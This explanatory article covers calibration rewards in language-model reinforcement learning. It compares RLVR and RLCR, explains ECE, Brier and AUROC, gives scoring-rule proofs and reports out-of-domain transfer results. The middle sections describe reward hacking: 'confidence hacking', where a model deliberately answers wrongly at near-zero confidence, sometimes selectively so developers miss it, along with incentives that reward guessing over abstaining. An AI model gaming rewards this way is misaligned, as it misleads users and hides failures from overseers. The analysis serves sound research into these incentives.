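# Training language models with calibration rewards, and whether their stated confidence carries over to new domains

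## Why reasoning models overstate their confidence, and how confidence is measured

A large language model can give, along with its answer, a probability between 0 and 1 that the answer is right. This number is the model's stated confidence, which papers call verbalized confidence. It is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.7 are correct. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a chain of thought before answering, tend to be poorly calibrated because they state confidence close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to correct this during training with a calibration reward, which depends on both the stated confidence and whether the answer was right.

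Overconfidence matters when people or software act on a model's stated confidence. Some systems use it to route answers, and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes that a confidently wrong answer then gets past the filter meant to catch it. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes a model that states 95 percent confidence but is right half the time, leaving its users with no signal to seek a second opinion.

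### A reward of one or zero

The standard recipe for training reasoning models is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer collects questions with known answers, the model writes a response to each, and a program compares the final answer with the known one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, write the reward as

$$R(y, y^*) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \equiv y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

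where $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the known answer, and $\equiv$ means that the two match apart from formatting.

A separate algorithm turns these rewards into changes in the model. The usual choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question the model samples a group of $G$ responses, and GRPO compares each response's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group to get its advantage:

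$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and responses with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose that two of eight responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every token of a response, from the start of the reasoning to the end of the answer, receives the same advantage. (Damani and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, which can distort learning where confidence is badly off.)

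Expressions of doubt don't affect this calculation. A correct response gets +1.73 whether it presents its answer as certain or includes a warning about a shaky step, and even if the answer was a lucky guess. If phrases of doubt are more common in wrong responses, GRPO will make those phrases rarer as a side effect.

Guessing also scores higher on average than abstaining. A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average, and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about the benchmarks that developers use to rank models, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They imagine a Model A that signals uncertainty correctly and never invents facts, and a Model B that differs only in that it guesses whenever it is unsure. Model B gets the higher score. In a small trial, they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open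 model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a date picked at random would be right about once in 365 times, so under such scoring it still does better on average than no answer. The same four researchers later published the argument in *Nature*, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They criticize how tests are scored, but the RLVR reward has the same form, and Damani and colleagues draw the same conclusion about training.

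### From guessing to overconfidence

The expected reward from guessing explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but it does not fully explain why the model's stated confidence is high. The RLVR reward formula does not include stated confidence, so the reward is the same whether the model states 0.99 or 0.30. Something else must raise the stated confidence or keep it high.

Part of the explanation is that models are overconfident before this training starts. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested several model families on competition mathematics and found confidence far above accuracy in all of them. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, with GRPO on mathematics problems. On the AIME24 competition problems, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about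 0.001. Ma and colleagues measured token-based confidence, which they computed from the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, without asking it for a number. The experiment shows that RLVR sharpens the model's distribution over responses, but it is only indirect evidence about stated confidence.

Ma and colleagues also prove that, under a 0/1 reward with no term that keeps responses varied, a policy that puts all its probability on one correct response is among the best policies. They describe it as the best policy, but one that spreads its probability over several correct responses earns the same full reward. Because the reward does not require a policy to settle on one response, the measured rise in confidence is stronger evidence than the theorem.

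Damani and colleagues provide the direct evidence on stated confidence. Their RLVR model, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, wrote confidences between 85% and 100% on almost every question in every dataset they tried.

### What a model writes under a calibration reward

Damani and colleagues call their remedy reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). It rewards a correct answer and subtracts a penalty for the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. The model writes its reasoning first, then its answer, an analysis of the uncertainty in that answer, and finally its confidence. Under the longer of their two prompts, the model must use the analysis to point out where the reasoning could be wrong or the question ambiguous, and to name alternative approaches that might give another answer. The analysis must be specific and must not suggest fixes. Because the answer is already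 written, the analysis can change only the stated confidence.

One of their examples comes from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions on obscure matters. The question asks who received the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The right answer is Annick Bricaud, and three versions of the model all get it wrong:

- The RLCR model remarks in its reasoning that it would need to look the winner up, and then answers "Dr. David W. Schiedek". Its analysis observes that this person is not a well-known figure in oceanography. It states a confidence of 0.25.
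- The RLVR model asserts that the recipient was Laurence C. Smith and states a confidence of 100%.
- The base model, before any reinforcement learning, names Lisa Levin and states 0.95.

Training with RLCR did not teach the model the missing fact, and it still produced a name. Unlike the RLVR response, however, the RLCR response gives readers a reason to distrust the answer. The comparison is slightly unfair to the RLVR model, which never practised stating its confidence. Damani and colleagues obtained its confidence score by adding a sentence to the finished response, in which they said that thinking time was over and asked for a number between 0 and 100.

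### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Measuring calibration requires many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong. Each answer has a stated confidence $c$ and an outcome $z$ (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Confidence is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of $c$, the fraction of answers with that confidence that are right equals $c$.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** estimates how far a model is from this. The evaluator sorts $N$ answers into $M$ bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for the size of the bins:

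$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A lower score is better. Damani and colleagues use ten bins. The result depends somewhat on the binning, so some researchers vary it. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of confidence in reasoning models, adds a version in which every bin holds the same number of answers, and *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) replaces the bins with a smoothed estimate.

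**The Brier score** is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower scores are again better. On the Jerlov question, the RLCR response scores 0.25² = 0.0625, the base model about 0.90, and the RLVR model 1, the worst possible. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning its expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes how the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, and resolution measures how far accuracy at different confidence levels departs from it. A Brier score can therefore improve because stated confidence came closer to accuracy on average or because it became more informative, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

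Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high the confidence is overall. The usual measure is **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Among all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, AUROC is the share in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counted as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and chance gives 0.5.

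A model can be perfectly calibrated even when its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model might give ten answers, six right and four wrong, and state a confidence of 0.6 on each. All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and average confidence are both 0.6, so the ECE is 0. There are 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and every pair is a tie, which counts as half, so the AUROC is 12/24 = 0.5. The Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24. The table compares this with other ways of stating confidence, always with six right answers in ten.

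| Stated confidence | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on all ten answers | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 on all ten answers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on five answers (four right), 0.4 on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.99 on the six right answers, 0.95 on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

The model that divides its answers between 0.8 and 0.4 has the same ECE as the model that always writes 0.6, but its stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones, and both the Brier score and AUROC reflect this. By contrast, the model in the last row ranks its answers perfectly, but anyone who took its 0.95 at face value would be wrong every time.

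Constant confidence is a well-known problem. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it a degenerate case and therefore reports ECE and AUROC together. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) do the same in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*.

The row with 1.0 throughout is close to what RLVR produces in practice. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph, Damani and colleagues' RLVR model was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that always stated 100% confidence would get the same scores at that accuracy. The base model's ECE was worse, at 0.53, because it was right only 39.7% of the time. RLVR lowered ECE by raising accuracy while confidence stayed near 100%. Ma and colleagues warn that ECE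 can fall during reinforcement learning merely because the model gets more answers right. Other datasets give better evidence that RLVR damages calibration. Across six kinds of question outside the training task, accuracy barely changed, but average ECE rose from 0.40 in the base model to 0.46 after RLVR.

### What has to carry over

The usefulness of calibration rewards depends partly on whether a model that learns to state calibrated confidence on one kind of task stays calibrated on others. Developers can run reinforcement learning only where a program can check the answers, and people will use the model for much else. It also depends on how much accuracy the model loses when it is trained for calibration as well as correctness. On HotpotQA the loss looks negligible, with 62.1% right answers for RLCR against 63.0% for RLVR. However, Ma and colleagues, who trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics,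 report that RLCR was noticeably less accurate than ordinary GRPO. These two results are not enough to settle the disagreement.

Confidence can transfer to a new task in two senses, which papers do not always distinguish. It may transfer as a *ranking*, meaning that right answers still get higher numbers than wrong ones and AUROC stays well above 0.5. Or it may transfer as a *level*, meaning that the numbers also match the model's accuracy on the new task, so they drop when the questions get harder and ECE stays low. A model that had learned only to write 0.6 would look perfectly calibrated on a task where it is right 60% of the time, but it would still write 0.6 on every other task.

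Damani and colleagues' results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, show that a model's confidence can rank its answers fairly well while its overall level is far off. Both models had been trained on HotpotQA questions. On CommonsenseQA, the RLCR model was right 91.3% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.73 and an ECE of 0.30. The RLVR model was right 90.8% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE of 0.09. RLVR's ECE was lower because it writes nearly 100% everywhere and most of its answers on this test were right. Damani and colleagues themselves call the agreement spurious. The RLCR model ranked its answers much better than chance but set its confidence much too low. With more than nine answers in ten correct, there is little room for overconfidence, so most of its error must be excess caution. A constant confidence of 0.6, which carries no information about which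 answers are right, would have scored an ECE of 0.31 on the same answers, almost the same as RLCR's 0.30.

A model's confidence level can also fail to follow difficulty within a single subject. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on mathematics and compared its results on two benchmarks, Math500 and the harder MinervaMath. The model's first-attempt accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

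Whether ranking is enough depends on the use. A developer who samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest confidence needs only the ranking, as does someone who wants to discard the least certain tenth of a batch. A clinic that sends every answer below 0.8 to a doctor also needs the level to be right, and so does a reader who takes the number as a probability. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether the confidence values themselves are meaningful. That is a fair criticism for the clinic's use, but too harsh for the developer's. A wrong level is also easier to repair than a poor ranking. With some labelled examples from the new task, a developer can rescale all the confidences up or down. As *EpiCaR* points out, such a shift leaves AUROC unchanged. For the same reason, no rescaling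 that preserves the order of the answers can fix a ranking that has fallen to chance.

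## What a combined reward for correctness and calibration encourages, in theory

Under a calibration reward, a model chooses both its answer and the confidence it states. If the reward depended only on how well that confidence matched whether the answer was correct, the model could write nonsense, state a confidence of 0, and be perfectly calibrated. A proof that a calibration reward works has to show both that a model gets the most reward by stating its true chance of being right and that it gets more reward for answers that are more likely to be right.

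### The RLCR reward

A scoring rule $S(c, z)$ assigns a loss to a stated confidence $c$ once the outcome $z$ is known (1 for right, 0 for wrong). In symbols, the rule is proper if, for an answer with probability $p$ of being right,

$$p\,S(p,1) + (1-p)\,S(p,0) \;\le\; p\,S(c,1) + (1-p)\,S(c,0) \quad \text{for every } c$$

Suppose a model's answer has probability $p$ of being right. A scoring rule is strictly proper if stating confidence $p$ gives a lower expected loss than stating any other confidence. The Brier score is strictly proper. It equals $(c-z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The log score, which is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one, is also strictly proper.

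Damani and colleagues subtract the Brier score from the usual reward for correctness:

$$R_{\text{RLCR}} = z - (c - z)^2$$

If the model states confidence $c$, a right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 1.0, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, which averages 0.36. Under RLVR, it would average 0.60 whatever confidence it stated.

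An answer is already either right or wrong when the model writes it, but as Damani and colleagues note, a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which it is. The "60% chance", $p$, can be thought of as the share of right answers among all the cases that the model can't tell apart from this one.

### Why the best answer also earns the most

The expected reward for stating confidence $c$ on an answer with probability $p$ of being right is

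$$p\left[1-(1-c)^2\right] - (1-p)\,c^2 \;=\; 2pc - c^2 \;=\; p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Both parts of Damani and colleagues' theorem follow from the last expression. The term $(c-p)^2$ is the cost of misstating the confidence, and it vanishes only at $c = p$, so honesty is the best policy for any answer. An honest model then earns $p^2$, which rises with $p$. The highest expected reward therefore goes to the answer most likely to be right, stated with its true probability. (The proof in their appendix is more general and contains some sign slips, but the result is correct.)

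The reward also favours confidence that varies with the model's chance of being right on each question. The model in the earlier table is right 80% of the time on half its questions and 40% of the time on the rest. If it states 0.6 on everything, it earns 0.36 on average. If it can distinguish the two halves and states 0.8 on the first and 0.4 on the second, it earns (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.40.

RLCR gives the model only a weak incentive to improve accuracy on questions it rarely gets right, which may be the ones where it has most to learn. This is an inference from the formula, and the effect was not measured in the paper that proves the theorem. Under RLVR the expected reward is $p$, so its slope is 1 everywhere. Under RLCR with honest confidence, the slope is $2p$. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 15% therefore adds 0.10 to the expected reward under RLVR but only 0.02 under RLCR. Raising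 it from 85% to 95% adds 0.10 under RLVR and 0.18 under RLCR.

The same effect appears in a single response, where a right answer stated with confidence $c$ earns $2c$ more reward than a wrong one stated with the same confidence. Early in training, while the model still states nearly 1.0 on everything, that difference is about 2, twice the difference under RLVR. It shrinks on hard questions as the model learns to state low confidence there. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, a step Damani and colleagues leave out. Including it would cancel much of this effect by putting easy and hard questions on a common scale.

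### When giving up earns more than trying

The Brier score is not the only option, so Damani and colleagues consider any reward of the form $\lambda z - S(c,z)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule and $\lambda$ is the bonus for a right answer. An honest model then expects to earn

$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

For accuracy to pay, $W$ must not fall as $p$ rises. Differentiating gives

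$$W'(p) = \lambda - S(p,1) + S(p,0) - \left[\,p\,S'(p,1) + (1-p)\,S'(p,0)\,\right]$$

where the prime on $S$ means the slope with respect to the stated confidence. The bracket is zero, because $c = p$ minimizes the expected loss and the slope at a minimum is zero. What remains is the condition

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for all } p$$

A right answer must never earn less than a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. This could fail at low confidence, because the scoring rule penalizes a model for calling an answer "probably wrong" when it is right. The bonus for correctness must be large enough to offset that penalty.

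For the Brier score, the difference is $(1-p)^2 - p^2 = 1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is the smallest that always offsets it. For the log score, the difference is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0, so no finite bonus can always offset it.

If the condition fails, a model can gain by confidence hacking, which means giving a deliberately wrong or empty answer with a confidence near 0 because it earns more than an honest attempt. The size of the Brier term matters here as well. If a developer doubles it to strengthen calibration and leaves the bonus at 1, an honest model expects

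$$p - 2p(1-p) = p(2p - 1)$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 1/2. A wrong answer at confidence 0 earns exactly 0, so the model does better to throw away every question on which it is more likely wrong than right. The break-even point for the log score with a bonus of 1 is higher still, at about 0.648, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under several rewards. Giving up earns 0 in every row, or very nearly 0 in the last.

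| Reward | $p$ = 0.1 | $p$ = 0.3 | $p$ = 0.6 | $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR (correctness only) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| RLCR (correctness minus Brier) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness minus log loss | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Minus Brier, no correctness term | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss, clipped | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.84 |

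The theoretical objection to training with a confidence reward and no correctness term, when the training can also change the answers, is that every uncertain attempt earns less than failing on purpose. Even a perfect model only ties with one that always fails on purpose.

Under the doubled Brier reward, the expected reward falls as the chance of success $p$ goes from 0 to 1/4, then rises. A model with a 40% chance of success would earn slightly more by raising it to 45%, but would earn more still by abandoning the question. The formula alone doesn't determine which of these a training run will find.

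Clipping the stated confidence repairs the log score if the developer also sets the weights correctly. If the model can't state a confidence below $\epsilon$ or above $1-\epsilon$, the difference $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$ can't exceed $\ln\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ this limit is about 4.6, so a bonus of 1 would still be too small. The developer must either raise the bonus to 4.6 or divide the log score by 4.6. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a clipped log reward with this division built in. Tan and colleagues weight their log score by $1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19, so hacking raises the expected reward only at confidences below 1/203, which is lower than the 1/202 minimum their models could express.

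Tan and colleagues point out that hacking can be selective. A model may give up on hard questions and keep improving on easy ones, so overall accuracy rises and the developer never notices the hacking. Tan and colleagues observed this in training, though Damani and colleagues found that training with a log reward on HotpotQA did not cause it.

### A simpler test for any reward

Tan and colleagues describe a reward by two functions of the model's stated confidence $c$, with $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. RLCR uses $f(c) = 1-(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -c^2$, while RLVR uses $f(c) = 1$ and $g(c) = 0$. They ask which pairs of functions make honest confidence earn the highest expected reward and never reward a model more, on average, for having a lower chance of being right.

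Honesty requires that $p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$ reach its maximum at $c = p$, so its slope there must be zero for every $p$. This ties the two functions together. Their slopes must take the form

$$f'(c) = (1-c)\,m(c), \qquad g'(c) = -c\,m(c)$$

for a single function $m(c)$ that is never negative. (Tan and colleagues write the same thing with $h = -m$.) The slope of the expected reward with respect to the stated confidence then works out as $(p-c)\,m(c)$, which is positive below $p$ and negative above it. So $m(c)$ measures how strongly the reward pulls confidence towards the truth in the neighbourhood of $c$. For RLCR it is 2 everywhere. For RLVR it is 0, and nothing pulls at all.

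The payoff of a right answer over a wrong one is $f(c) - g(c)$, and its slope is $m(c)$. It can therefore only grow or stay level as confidence rises, and it is smallest at confidence 0. That leaves one thing to check:

$$f(0) \ge g(0)$$

If a function is undefined at 0, this check uses its limit as $c$ approaches 0. A reward that has the right slopes and passes the check gives a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. If $m$ is also positive everywhere, honest confidence is the only optimum. RLCR passes with equality, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at confidence 0. The doubled Brier reward fails because $f(0) = -1$ and $g(0) = 0$. The log reward also fails, because $f$ falls to minus infinity as $c$ approaches 0.

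Tan and colleagues present this as a generalization of Damani and colleagues' result, because the bonus for a right answer may now vary with confidence. But the two forms cover the same smooth rewards, since any pair that rewards honesty can be rewritten as a fixed bonus minus some proper scoring rule. The new form does provide an easier test, and it makes clear that a reward can be unbounded and still safe. A penalty that grows without limit for confident wrong answers is harmless in this respect, because only penalties on unconfident right answers cause trouble.

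They also prove that if the prompt allows only certain values, such as whole percentages, the best choice under such a reward is one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability. The stated confidence then differs from the true probability by at most the distance between neighbouring values. This matters in practice because models write rounded numbers.

### Exams with a penalty for wrong answers

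A different argument, which starts from how people grade exams, leads to the same family of rewards. Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluators tell a model how they will score errors and abstentions. In their scheme, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0, and "I don't know" a value $t$ between 0 and 1. If abstaining earns 0.75, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

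An equivalent scheme gives 0 for abstaining and subtracts $t/(1-t)$ for a wrong answer. Answering is then worth $p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$ on average, which is positive only if $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point at $t = 0.5$, 3 points at $t = 0.75$ and 9 points at $t = 0.9$. (Kalai and colleagues' 2025 preprint gives 2 points for $t = 0.75$, which is a slip.)

Wu and colleagues first tried to train on such exams directly, with a random threshold in every prompt, but their model hardly responded to the threshold. They then had the model state a confidence and derived a reward by averaging over thresholds. Imagine a user who acts on an answer only if the stated confidence is at least $t$ and otherwise treats it as "I don't know". On the first scale, thresholds up to $c$ yield $z$ and thresholds above $c$ yield $t$. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average score is

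$$\int_0^c z\,dt + \int_c^1 t\,dt \;=\; cz + \frac{1-c^2}{2}$$

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives $2cz - c^2$, which equals the RLCR reward. Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best, so RLCR trains a model to do as well as possible for a user whose standard of certainty is unknown.

On the second scale, the one with error penalties, the same uniform average gives

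$$f(c) = c, \qquad g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$$

Tan and colleagues call this the Brier-log hybrid, because it behaves like half the Brier reward at low confidence and like the log score at high confidence. They credit it to *BAS* (2026), which uses the idea to evaluate models. To get RLCR on this scale, one has to weight the thresholds by $2(1-t)$, so that lenient users count for more and very strict ones for almost nothing:

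$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad -\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = -c^2$$

Both scales give the same rule for when to answer at any single threshold, but they weight the thresholds differently. With error penalties, a mistake at $t = 0.99$ loses 99 points, so the strictest users dominate the average. On the first scale, no exam is worth more than 1 point. Assuming that all thresholds are equally likely therefore doesn't determine a single reward unless the developer also chooses a scale. A developer with actual users in mind would do better to ask how much a wrong answer harms them.

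Tan and colleagues prove that the correspondence is complete. Any non-negative weighting $w(t)$ of the thresholds, as long as its integral is finite up to every confidence below 1, produces a reward that is safe from hacking:

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

Conversely, every safe reward of the smooth kind they consider is such an average plus one constant for right answers and an equal or smaller one for wrong answers. Choosing a calibration reward therefore means deciding, knowingly or not, which users the model should serve best.

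A developer may want the model to abstain when its chances are poor, for instance where a wrong guess could spread a falsehood. To encourage this, Tan and colleagues start from a safe reward, pick a confidence $t$, and subtract $f(t)$ from the reward for right answers and $g(t)$ from the reward for wrong ones. With RLCR as the starting reward, an honest attempt then earns $(p-t)^2$ on average. If the grader counts an abstention as a wrong answer at confidence 0, abstaining earns $t^2$, so trying is better only if $p$ exceeds $2t$. The threshold for abstaining is then $2t$, rather than $t$ as Tan and colleagues describe it, and a developer who wants the model to abstain below 50% should set $t$ to 0.25.

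### Rewards that tolerate overconfidence or underconfidence

All strictly proper rewards have the same optimum, so an ideal learner would end up stating the same confidence under any of them. Real models miss the optimum, and the rewards differ in how they penalize those errors. Tan and colleagues measure the penalty as the expected reward a model loses by stating confidence $c$ when its probability of being correct is $p$. For RLCR this loss is $(c-p)^2$, which is the same whether the model is overconfident or underconfident by a given amount.

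For other rewards, the balance between the penalties for overconfidence and underconfidence depends on $m(c)$. If $m$ is larger at high confidence, the reward corrects a model more strongly when its confidence has drifted upwards, and it penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. The Brier-log hybrid, with $m(c) = 1/(1-c)$, is an extreme case. If $m$ is larger at low confidence, the reward penalizes underconfidence more. Tan and colleagues construct two adjustable families, Overconfidence-$k$ and Underconfidence-$k$, which favor overconfidence and underconfidence respectively, more strongly as $k$ grows. They place these families on a spectrum with RLVR at the overconfident end, RLCR in the middle and the hybrid at the underconfident end.

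The next table works this out for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

| Reward | Honest (0.6) earns | Loss from stating 0.8 | Loss from stating 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.44 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| RLCR | 0.36 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.29 | 0.065 | 0.043 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.23 | 0.077 | 0.038 |

Under the hybrid, overclaiming by 0.2 is penalized about twice as much as underclaiming by 0.2, and the gap widens near certainty. A wrong answer stated with 0.99 confidence earns −0.98 under RLCR and −3.62 under the hybrid. *BAS* found that rare but highly overconfident errors like this made models with similar ECE differ greatly on its measure.

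Tan and colleagues place RLVR at the end of this spectrum because Overconfidence-$k$ approaches it as $k$ grows. But RLVR isn't biased towards overconfidence by the definition, since it doesn't penalize misstated confidence in either direction. The theory explains why RLVR fails to correct a model that starts out overconfident, but it doesn't predict that RLVR would make an underconfident model overconfident.

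A tilted reward makes sense only if the model can't reach the optimum, perhaps because it is small or its training is unstable. A developer might then accept some excess caution in exchange for fewer confident errors. Whether a trained model leans the same way as its reward has to be tested, because the definition of tilt compares only errors of equal size above and below the true probability.

### Absolute error

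It might seem simpler to penalize the plain distance $|c - z|$ between confidence and outcome. This is not a proper scoring rule. The expected distance is

$$p(1-c) + (1-p)c \;=\; p + (1-2p)\,c$$

which is a straight line in $c$, so the best confidence is always at one end. With $p = 0.6$, stating 0.6 costs 0.48 on average and stating 1.0 costs only 0.40. A model trained on this penalty should round every probability above one half up to 1 and every probability below it down to 0, which is close to the behaviour that calibration rewards are supposed to cure. Adding a bonus of 1 for correctness doesn't help. Below $p = 1/2$ the best confidence is 0, where a right answer earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one also earns 0, so the model gains nothing from being right.

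Penalizing the absolute difference can encourage calibration if the target is a success rate instead of a single outcome. Suppose a developer samples many responses to a question, finds that 60% are right, and penalizes $|c - 0.6|$, where $c$ is the stated confidence. The best confidence is then 0.6. Ma and colleagues use roughly this kind of penalty, based on the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. Tan and colleagues object that it isn't a proper scoring rule and so doesn't necessarily encourage calibration. It isn't a proper scoring rule by definition, but their conclusion about calibration is too strong for a reward whose target is the success rate itself.

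Such a reward also has limits. The developer has to estimate the success rate from a few samples, and absolute error draws confidence towards the median of the estimates, not their mean. If the model gets a question right 5% of the time, all eight responses in a group of eight are wrong about two times in three (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66), so the median estimate is 0 and the best confidence is also 0. Squared error against the same estimates would lead to 0.05. And if the target is purely the question's success rate, every response to that question has the same target, whether it is right or wrong. The model would learn how hard the question is but would have no incentive to lower its confidence in a particular attempt that went badly. RLCR provides that incentive because it scores each response against its own outcome.

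### What the proofs leave out

The theorems identify which behaviour gets the highest reward, but they don't show that training will produce it. GRPO adjusts a model in small steps based on a limited number of samples, and it can settle on a worse behaviour or stop before reaching the best one. The proofs also assume that the model can set its confidence on each question independently. In practice, one network produces all the confidences, so a change that corrects them on some questions will also change them on others.

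The probability $p$ in the proofs is the probability that the checker accepts the answer. Damani and colleagues grade HotpotQA answers by exact string match, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. A perfectly trained model would lower its confidence to account for these rejections. Tan and colleagues list grading noise among the limits of their work. Because of this noise, even a model that is ideally calibrated on the training task is calibrated to a particular grader's decisions.

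The proofs also don't guarantee that the model can tell which questions it will get right. If it can't, it earns the highest reward available to it by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

Most importantly for transfer, the expected reward is an average over the training questions. Two models trained on HotpotQA could behave identically there, both stating their true chance of being right. On chemistry questions, one might still do this while the other always states 1.0. Both would earn the same reward in training, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the first model rather than the second.

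## Tests on kinds of question the model was not trained on

A model that states calibrated confidence on its training task may have learned only how often it is right on that task. To find out whether calibration carries over to other tasks, Damani and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with RLCR on HotpotQA and tested it on six other question sets. They trained a second copy on mathematics problems with numerical answers and tested it on five sets from outside mathematics.

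The six sets for the HotpotQA-trained model are:

- **SimpleQA**, 4,326 short questions about obscure facts
- **TriviaQA**, 2,000 trivia questions, which the model has to answer from memory
- **CommonsenseQA**, 1,220 multiple-choice questions of everyday knowledge
- **GPQA**, 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry
- **MATH-500**, 500 problems of varied difficulty from a larger mathematics benchmark
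- **GSM8K**, 1,319 grade-school word problems

For the mathematics-trained model, the last two belong to the training domain, and HotpotQA takes their place.

These sets differ widely in difficulty. Before any reinforcement learning, the model answers 13.5% of SimpleQA questions and 88.6% of CommonsenseQA questions correctly. To be calibrated on both, it would have to state low confidence on SimpleQA and high confidence on CommonsenseQA, though the prompt doesn't indicate how hard the questions are.

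### Averages in both directions

RLCR had the lowest average ECE and the highest average AUROC in both directions. The table compares it with the base model, RLVR, and a separate classifier. The classifier is a second 7B model that predicts from the RLVR model's response whether the answer is right, which doubles the compute. Damani and colleagues trained one classifier on log loss and another on squared error, and the table shows whichever had the lower ECE.

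| Source of confidence | AUROC, after HotpotQA | Brier | ECE | AUROC, after mathematics | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| RLVR | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Better classifier | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 on every answer (calculated) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

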